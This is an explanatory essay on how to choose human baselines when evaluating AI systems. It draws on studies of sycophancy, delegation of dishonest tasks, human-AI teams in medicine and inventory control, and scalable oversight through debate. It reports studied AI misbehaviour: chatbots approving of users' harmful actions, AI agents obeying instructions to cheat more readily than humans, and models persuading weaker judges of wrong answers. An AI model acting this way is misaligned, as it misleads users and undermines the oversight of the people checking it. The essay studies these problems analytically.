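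The questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage that the participant didn't share. The researchers filtered one set of questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. With its standard prompt, GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.21 out of 1 on the full test and 0.28 on the unfiltered questions. The filter therefore explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-3 and the participant.

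### Summaries better than the originals

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported one of the first cases in which people preferred an RLHF model's output to human work. The models summarised Reddit posts, and the human baseline was the summary each poster had included with their own post. Paid judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate such summaries. After an adjustment for length, the figure for a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model was about 65%.

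The Reddit users who summarised their own posts weren't professional summarisers. They wrote for free, often in a hurry, and some wanted to amuse readers or get them to read the full post. The judges wanted accurate and complete summaries, and the models had learned from judgements of the same kind. The result shows that the models did better than typical Reddit users at writing the summaries the judges wanted, which wasn't quite what those users were trying to do. Trained editors following the judges' instructions would have been a much harder baseline.

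Stiennon and colleagues found an even weaker human baseline in a standard collection of news articles. Their judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary supplied with it. A program that copied those three sentences could therefore score higher than the human summaries, which is one reason the researchers chose Reddit for their main experiments.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

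A model's sycophancy can be compared with that of people who give advice, as well as with that of earlier versions of the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what a user had done, using three sets of material, each with a different human standard.

| Material | Human standard | Human approval | Average model approval |
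|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | Replies from Reddit users and professional columnists | 39% | "47% more" |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes | The top comment blamed the poster | 0% | 51% |
| Over 6,000 statements of problematic actions | The action could cause harm | None measured | 47% |

The "47% more" in the first row could mean an approval rate of 57%, if the increase is relative, or 86%, if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests percentage points. Either way, the models approved considerably more often than the people did.

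The people in the first row were columnists and Reddit users whose replies other users had voted to the top. Those replies are probably more carefully written than average advice and came from strangers with no friendship to protect. Close friends might well approve more often. Therapists might avoid giving a verdict, and the main measure excludes answers without an explicit verdict. For the median model, that measure covered 885 of the 3,027 answers, although other ways of counting produced the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues note that the human replies probably reflect American norms, and they don't present 39% as the ideal rate.

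The human rate in the second row is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts. The posts came from a forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those whose top comment said yes. If 20% of individual readers had sided with the posters (an invented figure), using a randomly chosen reader as the baseline would have made the gap 31 points instead of 51. Had the researchers kept only posts whose top comment cleared the poster, the human rate would have been 100% and no model could have looked sycophantic by comparison. The 51% is still worrying as a measure of disagreement with a community's considered verdict, but that verdict is closer to a standard for how one should respond than to a measure of how people typically do.

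The third row has no human rate for comparison. Two research assistants read 388 of the statements. One judged that 85% described actions that would be harmful to affirm, and the other judged that 97% did. These judgements support rare approval as the required standard, but they don't measure how often people would approve in conversation.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that took their side, and the others used one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first group rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the second and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. These differences combine the effect of approval with the effect of criticism. Separating the two would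 require a comparison with a neutral chatbot, a human adviser or a group that received no advice.

### Dishonest instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI models as agents carrying out another person's instructions. In the main task, participants earned more money when the agent reported a higher die roll, which gave them a reason to ask for false reports. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently request more cheating from AI agents than from human ones. But the AI agents were far more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the AI agents' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

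The human agents were recruited online and had no job to lose and no continuing relationship with the person giving orders. Employees who feared dismissal might have obeyed more often, narrowing the gap, while auditors who could lose their licence might have obeyed less often, widening it. If the standard requires agents to refuse to lie for money, both the people and the machines failed, and the machines failed by more. The models tested are several generations old, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

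An agent's obedience is only part of the harm:

share of cases with cheating = share of people who ask for it × share of agents who comply

Köbis and colleagues found that the way people gave orders affected how many of them were honest. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could set a machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. A company that compared AI and human agents only on their responses to a fixed set of dishonest orders would miss this change in the people giving the orders.

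### An employer's standard

The choice of human standard matters in capability tests too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The same work could meet a less demanding standard. For example, a company that would otherwise pay a contractor for a rough first version might accept work that Epoch would send back to an employee.

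*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the employee standard and describes an earlier round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A score is the share of the grading criteria that the work meets, and only 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. If a task had 10 independent criteria and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all 10 in about 1% of attempts. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model can meet most of the criteria and still almost never complete a task.

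The employee standard is what Epoch requires of finished work. Epoch says it would have rejected or revised every model submission in the earlier round if a person had handed it in. Employees' first drafts probably need revision sometimes too, so a model could fall short of the standard and still match a typical first draft. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the earlier round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that a model can already do makes it more likely that the model will fail all the remaining ones.

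### Is a system as well behaved as a person safe enough?

Companies have an obvious use for human baselines in arguing that a system is ready to replace people. The argument runs as follows.

1. People do the job now, and society accepts the harm they cause at their present rate.
2. In a fair test, the system misbehaves no more often than those people.
3. A system that misbehaves no more often does no more harm.
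4. Replacing the people with the system therefore does no more harm than society already accepts, so the system is safe enough.

A rate of harm that society accepts from people may not be acceptable from an AI system. People often tolerate a rate of harm because nobody knows how to lower it. If a developer could halve a system's failures at little expense, the fact that it already matched human staff would be a poor reason not to. Many professions also require more skill than most people have, so a system that gave medical advice as safely as a typical adult would fall far below what patients expect of a doctor.

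Even if the comparison is fair and the rates are equal, the total harm may not be. It depends on volume and severity as well:

total harm = number of decisions × failure rate × average harm per failure

Staff who handle 10,000 dangerous requests a year and fail on 4% give 400 harmful answers. If a cheap assistant attracts a million such requests, the same failure rate would give 40,000. One defense of accepting the human failure rate is that the assistant also answers far more legitimate questions, so the harm per useful answer stays the same. This defense works for small, reversible mistakes such as a miscalculated refund, but it is much weaker if the extra requests come mainly from people looking for dangerous help, or if a single failure could be catastrophic.

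Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 workers each face a similar decision, and each gets it wrong with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between any two workers' errors, the variance of the number of errors is

1,000 × p(1 − p) × (1 + 999ρ)

If 1,000 decision-makers each have a 1% chance of making an error, they will make 10 errors on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation is about 3 if the errors are independent, but about 99 if they are perfectly correlated, because then either everyone makes the error or no one does. Correlated errors also make checking less effective. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of problems will both miss only 0.01%, but two identical copies of a model could both miss the full 1%.

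TruthfulQA's results give some evidence that models share errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans report how many of four large models from different families gave a false but informative answer to each question. On average, a model failed in this way on about 66% of questions. If the models' errors were independent, all four would have failed together on at most 19% of questions, and none would have failed on at most 1.3%. The actual figures were 25% and 4.9%. The models date from 2021 or earlier and the researchers chose the questions to expose misconceptions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But the results show that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

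People share errors too. They learn from the same textbooks, follow the same bad orders and believe the same myths, and those myths are probably the source of many of the false answers that models gave in TruthfulQA. Once someone has found a flaw in a model, the developer can also correct every copy at once, while retraining 1,000 employees is slow. Before then, however, a human workforce is more likely than a set of identical copies to include someone who notices that something is wrong.

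Accountability also complicates the comparison between people and models. An employer can dismiss a person who falsifies records, and a court can punish them. This threat keeps people's rate of misconduct down, and others accept the remaining misconduct partly because they can seek redress. A model has no job or liberty to lose. Defenders of the comparison can answer that the law could hold the company that makes or uses the system liable, that a company can usually pay more compensation than an employee, and that a system's logs may record its actions better than a person's memory does.

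This answer is convincing where the logs exist and the law makes clear who must pay. But Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that people can feel less responsible for what they order when they delegate it to a machine, even when the machine does only what they wanted. To find out whether replacing staff with machines increases misconduct, a company would have to compare the whole arrangement, including what managers ask for, before and after the change.

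## People working with AI

When staff keep their jobs and work with an AI system, evaluators can compare the result with two different baselines. Human augmentation is how much better a person with AI does than the person alone. For human–AI synergy, the baseline is whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. If H is the person's score, A the AI's score and T the score of the two as a team, then

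augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Suppose a person scores 70 on a test, an AI scores 85, and the two working together score 80 (invented figures). The team scores 10 points higher than the person alone but 5 points lower than the AI alone, so the company that sells the AI can report a gain of 10 while a critic can report a loss of 5.

Augmentation and synergy differ by the AI's lead over the person, which is 15 points in this example. They are equal when the person is at least as good as the AI, so the choice of baseline mattered less when AI systems were weak. A better AI can move the two measures in opposite directions. If the next version scores 95 and raises the team's score to 85, augmentation grows from 10 to 15 while synergy falls from −5 to −10.

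Nearly all the studies below measure capability, such as accuracy or quality of work, rather than alignment. They matter for alignment because evaluators can only tell whether a model helps people by testing people who use it.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of the AI systems in them were generative. The same researchers' October 2026 update, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review.

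| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes with an AI-alone score | 370 | 171 |
| Team against person alone (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both reviews found that people did better with AI than without it, but that teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

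The unit is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small samples. If s were 20 points in the invented test, the gain of 10 would be a g of about 0.5 and the loss of 5 a g of about −0.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average team does better than about 70% of people working alone. Researchers can use g to pool results for accuracy, speed and creativity marks, but an employer may value a gain of half a standard deviation in speed much less than the same gain in accuracy.

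Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update (9%), drawn from 54 of the 451 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. The other 397 experiments could show whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. The 2024 review couldn't show how common this omission was, because it included only experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

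The 54 experiments may also be unusual, because researchers might be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. That would make losses look more common than they are. The update's two averages come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the AI's typical lead over people.

The loss remained in Vaccaro and colleagues' checks. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced it from −0.35 to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The gain over people alone is less secure in one respect, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent from another company found no wrong averages, standard deviations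 or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent ones.

The synergy baseline has a small bias too. Researchers take the higher of two measured averages, the person's and the AI's, and chance is more likely to have pushed the higher one up. If the person and the AI are equally good and each average has a standard error of 3 points, the higher average will exceed their true level by about 1.7 points on average, so a team exactly as good as either would appear to lose by that much. The bias shrinks as the gap between the person and the AI grows, so it can't explain losses where the AI is far ahead.

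### What goes with gains and losses

The results behind each average differ widely. The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. For synergy, it was 97.7% in the 2024 review and 93.8% in the update, so neither average is a good guide to a particular workplace.

In the 2024 review, synergy depended heavily on who was better alone, and also on the kind of task. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). On tasks that involved choosing between set options, teams did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), but that gain wasn't clearly different from zero.

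Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the first pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

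Measured by augmentation, the team's improvement over people working alone, the AI helped more with hotel reviews than with birds. But the team did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews, while on birds it did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The update found larger augmentation where the AI was stronger than people, and better results on both measures where people and AI divided the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger augmentation, whereas in the 2024 analysis they had made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap, so these findings need to be tested in experiments before they can guide employers.

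### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people alone, models alone and people using models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

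| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average of three | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models | No clear difference |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers named one. On this measure, the models therefore did not provide even augmentation, and the people using them scored more than 60 percentage points below the models alone.

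When Bean and colleagues gave the models a full medical scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversations with participants they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

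The second loss came after the model had given good advice. Participants named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models had mentioned one to them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were right. The conditions in participants' final answers were right 39% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

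When another language model played the patient in place of the human participants, 61% of answers included a relevant condition, which hid much of the problem. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario didn't predict real people's scores on this measure at all. Medical exam questions about the same conditions were also poor predictors.

Two features of the comparison make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. When tested alone, the models received a complete description that doctors had checked, which no patient at home has. Their 94.9% therefore measures what they could work out from good information. The scoring also counted an answer as right if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists. Participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so if the models listed more when working alone, they had more chances to be right.

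The control group was a demanding baseline in another way, because search engines and health websites are useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have done with no help at all. But the control group is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search the web, just as ordinary practice is the right comparison in the field trials discussed later.

### Newer trials

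Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. But stronger medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the models already had the knowledge and it was lost in their conversations with users. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes the gap mainly to users' difficulty in supplying context and tests an AI designed to ask for it.

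Two large trials compared AI health assistants with each other. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of an AI symptom checker to test whether follow-up questions made its list of likely conditions more accurate. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 adults, compared two structured assistants with a plain chatbot. Clinicians rated the structured assistants' conversations as more comprehensive, and users more often felt prepared for their appointments. Neither trial assigned anyone to go without AI, so they can show which assistant is better but can't measure augmentation or synergy. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* that even studies that include people have usually tested them separately from the software.

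In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases and could list three diagnoses for each. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Doctors with AI therefore scored about 20 percentage points higher than doctors without it (the augmentation) and about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone (a synergy of −20).

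The doctors with AI gave a first answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, so the trial has a second possible baseline. They got 25.4% of those first answers right, while the doctors who never had AI got 37.2% right. Comparing the first group's answers before and after the suggestions would show a gain of 32 points. The 20-point gain over the doctors without AI is more trustworthy, because doctors who expect help may put less effort into a first answer.

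The doctors without AI had no other reference material, which also made them easier to beat. Bentegeac and colleagues compare their result with a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which the control group could use conventional medical resources. Access to a model improved doctors' scores by only 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the control group. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it. The AI alone scored 90%. The trials also used different cases, so the baseline may not explain all of the variation in how much AI helped doctors. But the AI alone scored highest in all three trials.

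Many trials still compare people using AI only with people working without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' adjusted accuracy was 62.3% without an AI assistant and 74.6% with one. That is a useful improvement, but the two figures can't show whether the doctors added anything to the assistant's own diagnoses.

### When a team can win

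*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for a lack of synergy between a person and an AI. Working together may offer no benefit, because one is much more accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Or it may offer a benefit that they fail to achieve.

Both possibilities are easy to see when a person has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Let b be the share of questions that both get right, d the share that exactly one gets right, and q the share of those disagreements that the person settles correctly. Then

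T = b + d × q

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, as in the invented test, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 59.5% of questions, and exactly one is right on 36%. The AI is right in 71% of those disagreements, so the team can beat the AI only if the person settles more than 71% of them correctly. If the team scores 80%, the person settled 57% of them correctly, which is better than tossing a coin but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

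With perfect choices, this team could reach 95.5%. But if the person also missed every question the AI misses, the team could reach at most 85%, the AI's own score, so even perfect choices would produce no synergy.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove a more general limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* If the two team members' errors overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the better member. They then disagree mostly when both are unsure, so their confidence gives little indication of who is right. The proof assumes a particular statistical model of confidence and doesn't cover discussion, in which a person and an AI might reach an answer that neither started with.

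In the kidney trial, the doctors seem to have made too little use of GPT-5's correct answers. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Another 69 first answers were already right. If those make up the reported 25.4%, there were about 272 cases, and the doctor or GPT-5 was right at the start in about 91% of them. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore have beaten GPT-5's 77.1%. The doctors lost most by rejecting good advice, while only one of the 69 right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

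### Experiments that gave people no chance to learn

People might choose better if they found out how often the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most had given people little chance to learn this. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

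| Conditions in the experiment | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the loss with explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The pattern is plausible, because an explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never learns that it was wrong. But none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways. The row with both explanations and feedback is also based on just 24 effect sizes.

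Berger and colleagues argue that the existing experiments underestimate what teams could achieve. Most reported only average performance, which mixes people's early attempts with any later improvement. That is a good reason to run longer experiments with feedback, but the losses still matter because many real jobs provide little feedback either. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, so an experiment without feedback may be more realistic for that doctor.

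### A team that beat both members

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 people played a game of ordering stock for a shop. On a common scale, profits averaged 0.466 for people who had only a conventional ordering algorithm's advice and 0.482 for a language model with the same algorithm. People who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before making the final decision averaged 0.534. Taking the better of the person and the model for each of the three products gives a baseline of 0.484, which the human-AI teams exceeded by about 0.050, or 10%.

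People helped most where the model missed something about the situation. For example, some orders never arrived, but the model sometimes kept counting them as stock in transit. The players noticed and ordered more. How people and AI shared the work also mattered. When players could only give the model general guidance every four rounds, the average was 0.464, no better than the model alone.

The "person alone" in this experiment already had an algorithm's help, so the augmentation figure is specific to people with such tools. This doesn't weaken the synergy result, because players without the algorithm would have raised the baseline only if they had outscored the model.

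Human-AI teams can score higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone, even if no team beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the people score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, each team only matches its better member, but the teams average 55, compared with 50 for people alone and 50 for the AI.

Baek and colleagues therefore also estimated synergy against each person's own better option. The average was clearly positive for one product (0.048) and not clearly different from zero for the other two (−0.012 and 0.022). They then estimated the minimum share of players who benefited. For example, if 70% of people would score 50 or less with their better option, but only 30% of teams score 50 or less, at least 40% of people must have gained. The estimated minimum ranged from 30% to 60% of players,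 depending on the product.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence. The method looks for the largest gap between two groups, so it will always find some gap by chance, even if the groups are the same. With about 23 players in each group, that gap could average nearly 20 points. The 60% is harder to attribute to chance.

The 10% improvement is valuable to a shop owner even if some of it comes from weaker players copying the AI, since the owner may not know in advance who the weaker players are. The individual results matter more for the claim that people and AI achieve together what neither can alone, and those results are mixed.

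### The case against a single test

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán make four criticisms of treating synergy, which they call complementarity, as the main test of a human–AI team.

1. **The concept has little theory behind it.** Researchers define synergy by a score and don't explain how two judgements should combine into a better one.
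2. **It is available only afterwards.** Evaluators need the right answers to calculate it, so it can't tell a doctor whom to believe about today's patient.
3. **It measures only relative accuracy.** A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve synergy if together they are right 40% of the time. The overall figure can also hide worse results for some groups of patients, and it ignores fairness and accountability.
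4. **It ignores the size and cost of the gain.** A team that improves accuracy by one point and takes twice as long passes the same test as one that halves its errors in no extra time.

A team can also be reliable without synergy. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can outperform it, but a person who always accepts its answers will be perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that a history of synergy is evidence that a team is reliable, to be considered alongside evidence from validation, monitoring and clear responsibility.

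The last two criticisms are strong objections to using synergy as a pass mark, but they don't justify leaving out the AI-alone arm. An evaluator who wants to weigh accuracy against fairness or accountability needs to know how much accuracy is at stake. Evaluators can answer most of the objections by publishing all three scores, the time each arrangement took and the results for different groups.

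### Matching the baseline to the decision

| Decision | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Whether to give an AI to staff who must make the final decision | Team against staff with their usual tools |
| Whether a person should check an AI that could act alone | Team against AI alone |
| Whether a person, an AI or both should do the work | Team against the better of the two |
| Which of two AI assistants staff should use | Team with one against team with the other |

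Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's values differ from people's. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis can't use the AI alone, so the AI can be worth adopting even if doctors using it do no better than the AI would by itself. But Steyvers and Kumar point out that if the AI is more accurate and no legal or ethical reason requires a person, it is hard to explain why the person is there.

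Even where a person must stay responsible, the AI-alone score shows how much accuracy is lost by involving them. In the invented test, if the scores are percentages of cases handled correctly, the team makes 50 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the AI alone. A hospital might accept those extra mistakes if the doctor also prevents rare disasters that an accuracy test would miss, or if patients need someone accountable for the decision. It might also reduce the number of mistakes by training doctors to use the AI or by changing how the AI presents its suggestions.

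The safety argument for keeping a person involved depends on that person noticing the AI's errors, which neither augmentation nor synergy measures directly. An evaluator can test this by planting errors in the AI's advice and counting how many the person catches, with and without debate or another aid to human judgement. If the person catches almost none, their sign-off does little to make the decision safer, even though it makes them accountable for it.

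## Experiments on supervising a stronger model

A person can catch an AI's errors only if they can recognise them, which gets harder when the AI knows more than they do. RLHF has the same weakness. In a study by Wen and colleagues, human raters approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge, such as a person or a smaller model, supervise a stronger model accurately. In most experiments, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, gets some kind of help, and picks an answer. Researchers can compare the judge's accuracy with several baselines.

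| Baseline | How the answer is chosen | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge sees only the question and the two answers | The help is worth something |
| Consultancy | One model advises the judge and may argue for the wrong answer | The method is better than one-sided advice |
| Judge with the source | The judge reads everything the strong model has read | The method is better than direct access to the evidence |
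| Strong model alone | Nobody checks the model's answer | Supervising the model is more accurate than trusting it |

The most tested method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. Debate should work if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

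In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%. They chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer picked at random. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

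In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and totalled at most 900 words, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the story. In the final test, 21 trained people gave 953 verdicts across the different methods.

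| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Model judges scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help, 22 points higher than with consultancy and about 17 points lower than when they could read the story. People also scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help, but only 10 points higher than with consultancy. Quanta Magazine compared the model judges' 76% with debate to 54% in "debate-free" tests. The 54% is their consultancy score, but a reader could easily take it for their score with no help.

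The experiment gave debaters and judges different information, not different abilities. The 92.5% figure is therefore also a rough estimate of what the strong model would score alone. Anyone who trusted the model would do better to ask it directly than to hold a debate. Debate is meant for cases where that trust isn't justified, and the figure can't show what would happen if the model had a reason to lie.

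Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow partly because the baseline gets worse, so researchers who want to know whether debate itself is improving need to measure judges' accuracy under debate as well as the lead.

### Debates without hidden information

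When the judge can't see the story, debate can help just by supplying quotations from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge that lacks ability rather than information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, while the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, hid nothing. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models served as judges.

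Debate beat consultancy on every task. Its results against the judge alone were much less consistent.

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden | Debate against judge alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

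The two middle judges are the most informative about oversight, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. Debate gave those two judges little or no advantage when nothing was hidden from them. On the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate may be at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge arguments, but they didn't test this.

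### How consultancy favours debate

In these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time because the researchers tell it to. Let p be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, r the share of right advice that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that the judge accepts. Then

judge's accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If the model's advice is right 50% of the time, the judge is right 65% of the time. If the model chooses its own side and is right 84% of the time, the same judge is right 82% of the time. A debate in which the judge was right 75% of the time would score 10 points above the first baseline and 7 points below the second.

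Researchers call the second arrangement open consultancy. The 84% comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found that their consultant would have chosen the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored the same. They also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But they accepted the consultant's wrong choices as readily as its right ones, and caught many more wrong choices in open debate. The better method therefore depends on whether the aim is to get the most right answers or to notice when the model is wrong. Noticing wrong answers matters more in training, because approving one rewards the model for it.

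In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use open consultancy, where the model chooses which side to argue, as their baseline. A model trained to be as convincing as possible will then argue for the truth as long as the truth is easier to defend. A commenter doubted that it is, because an expert can make a plausible one-sided case that the square root of 3 is rational. If the truth has no advantage, a dishonest open consultant could mislead the judge every time, while a consultant assigned a random side argues for the truth half the time.

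The defence of the 50/50 design is that Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of RLHF, not as a practical way to get answers. In that worst case, people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned only to sound right. One of the experimenters also told Roger that a judge could score 90% without supervising anything, by agreeing with a model that is right 90% of the time. Starting both methods from 50% makes it easier to see how much useful information each one gives the judge. The experimenter also thought that the fair comparison for open consultancy was open debate.

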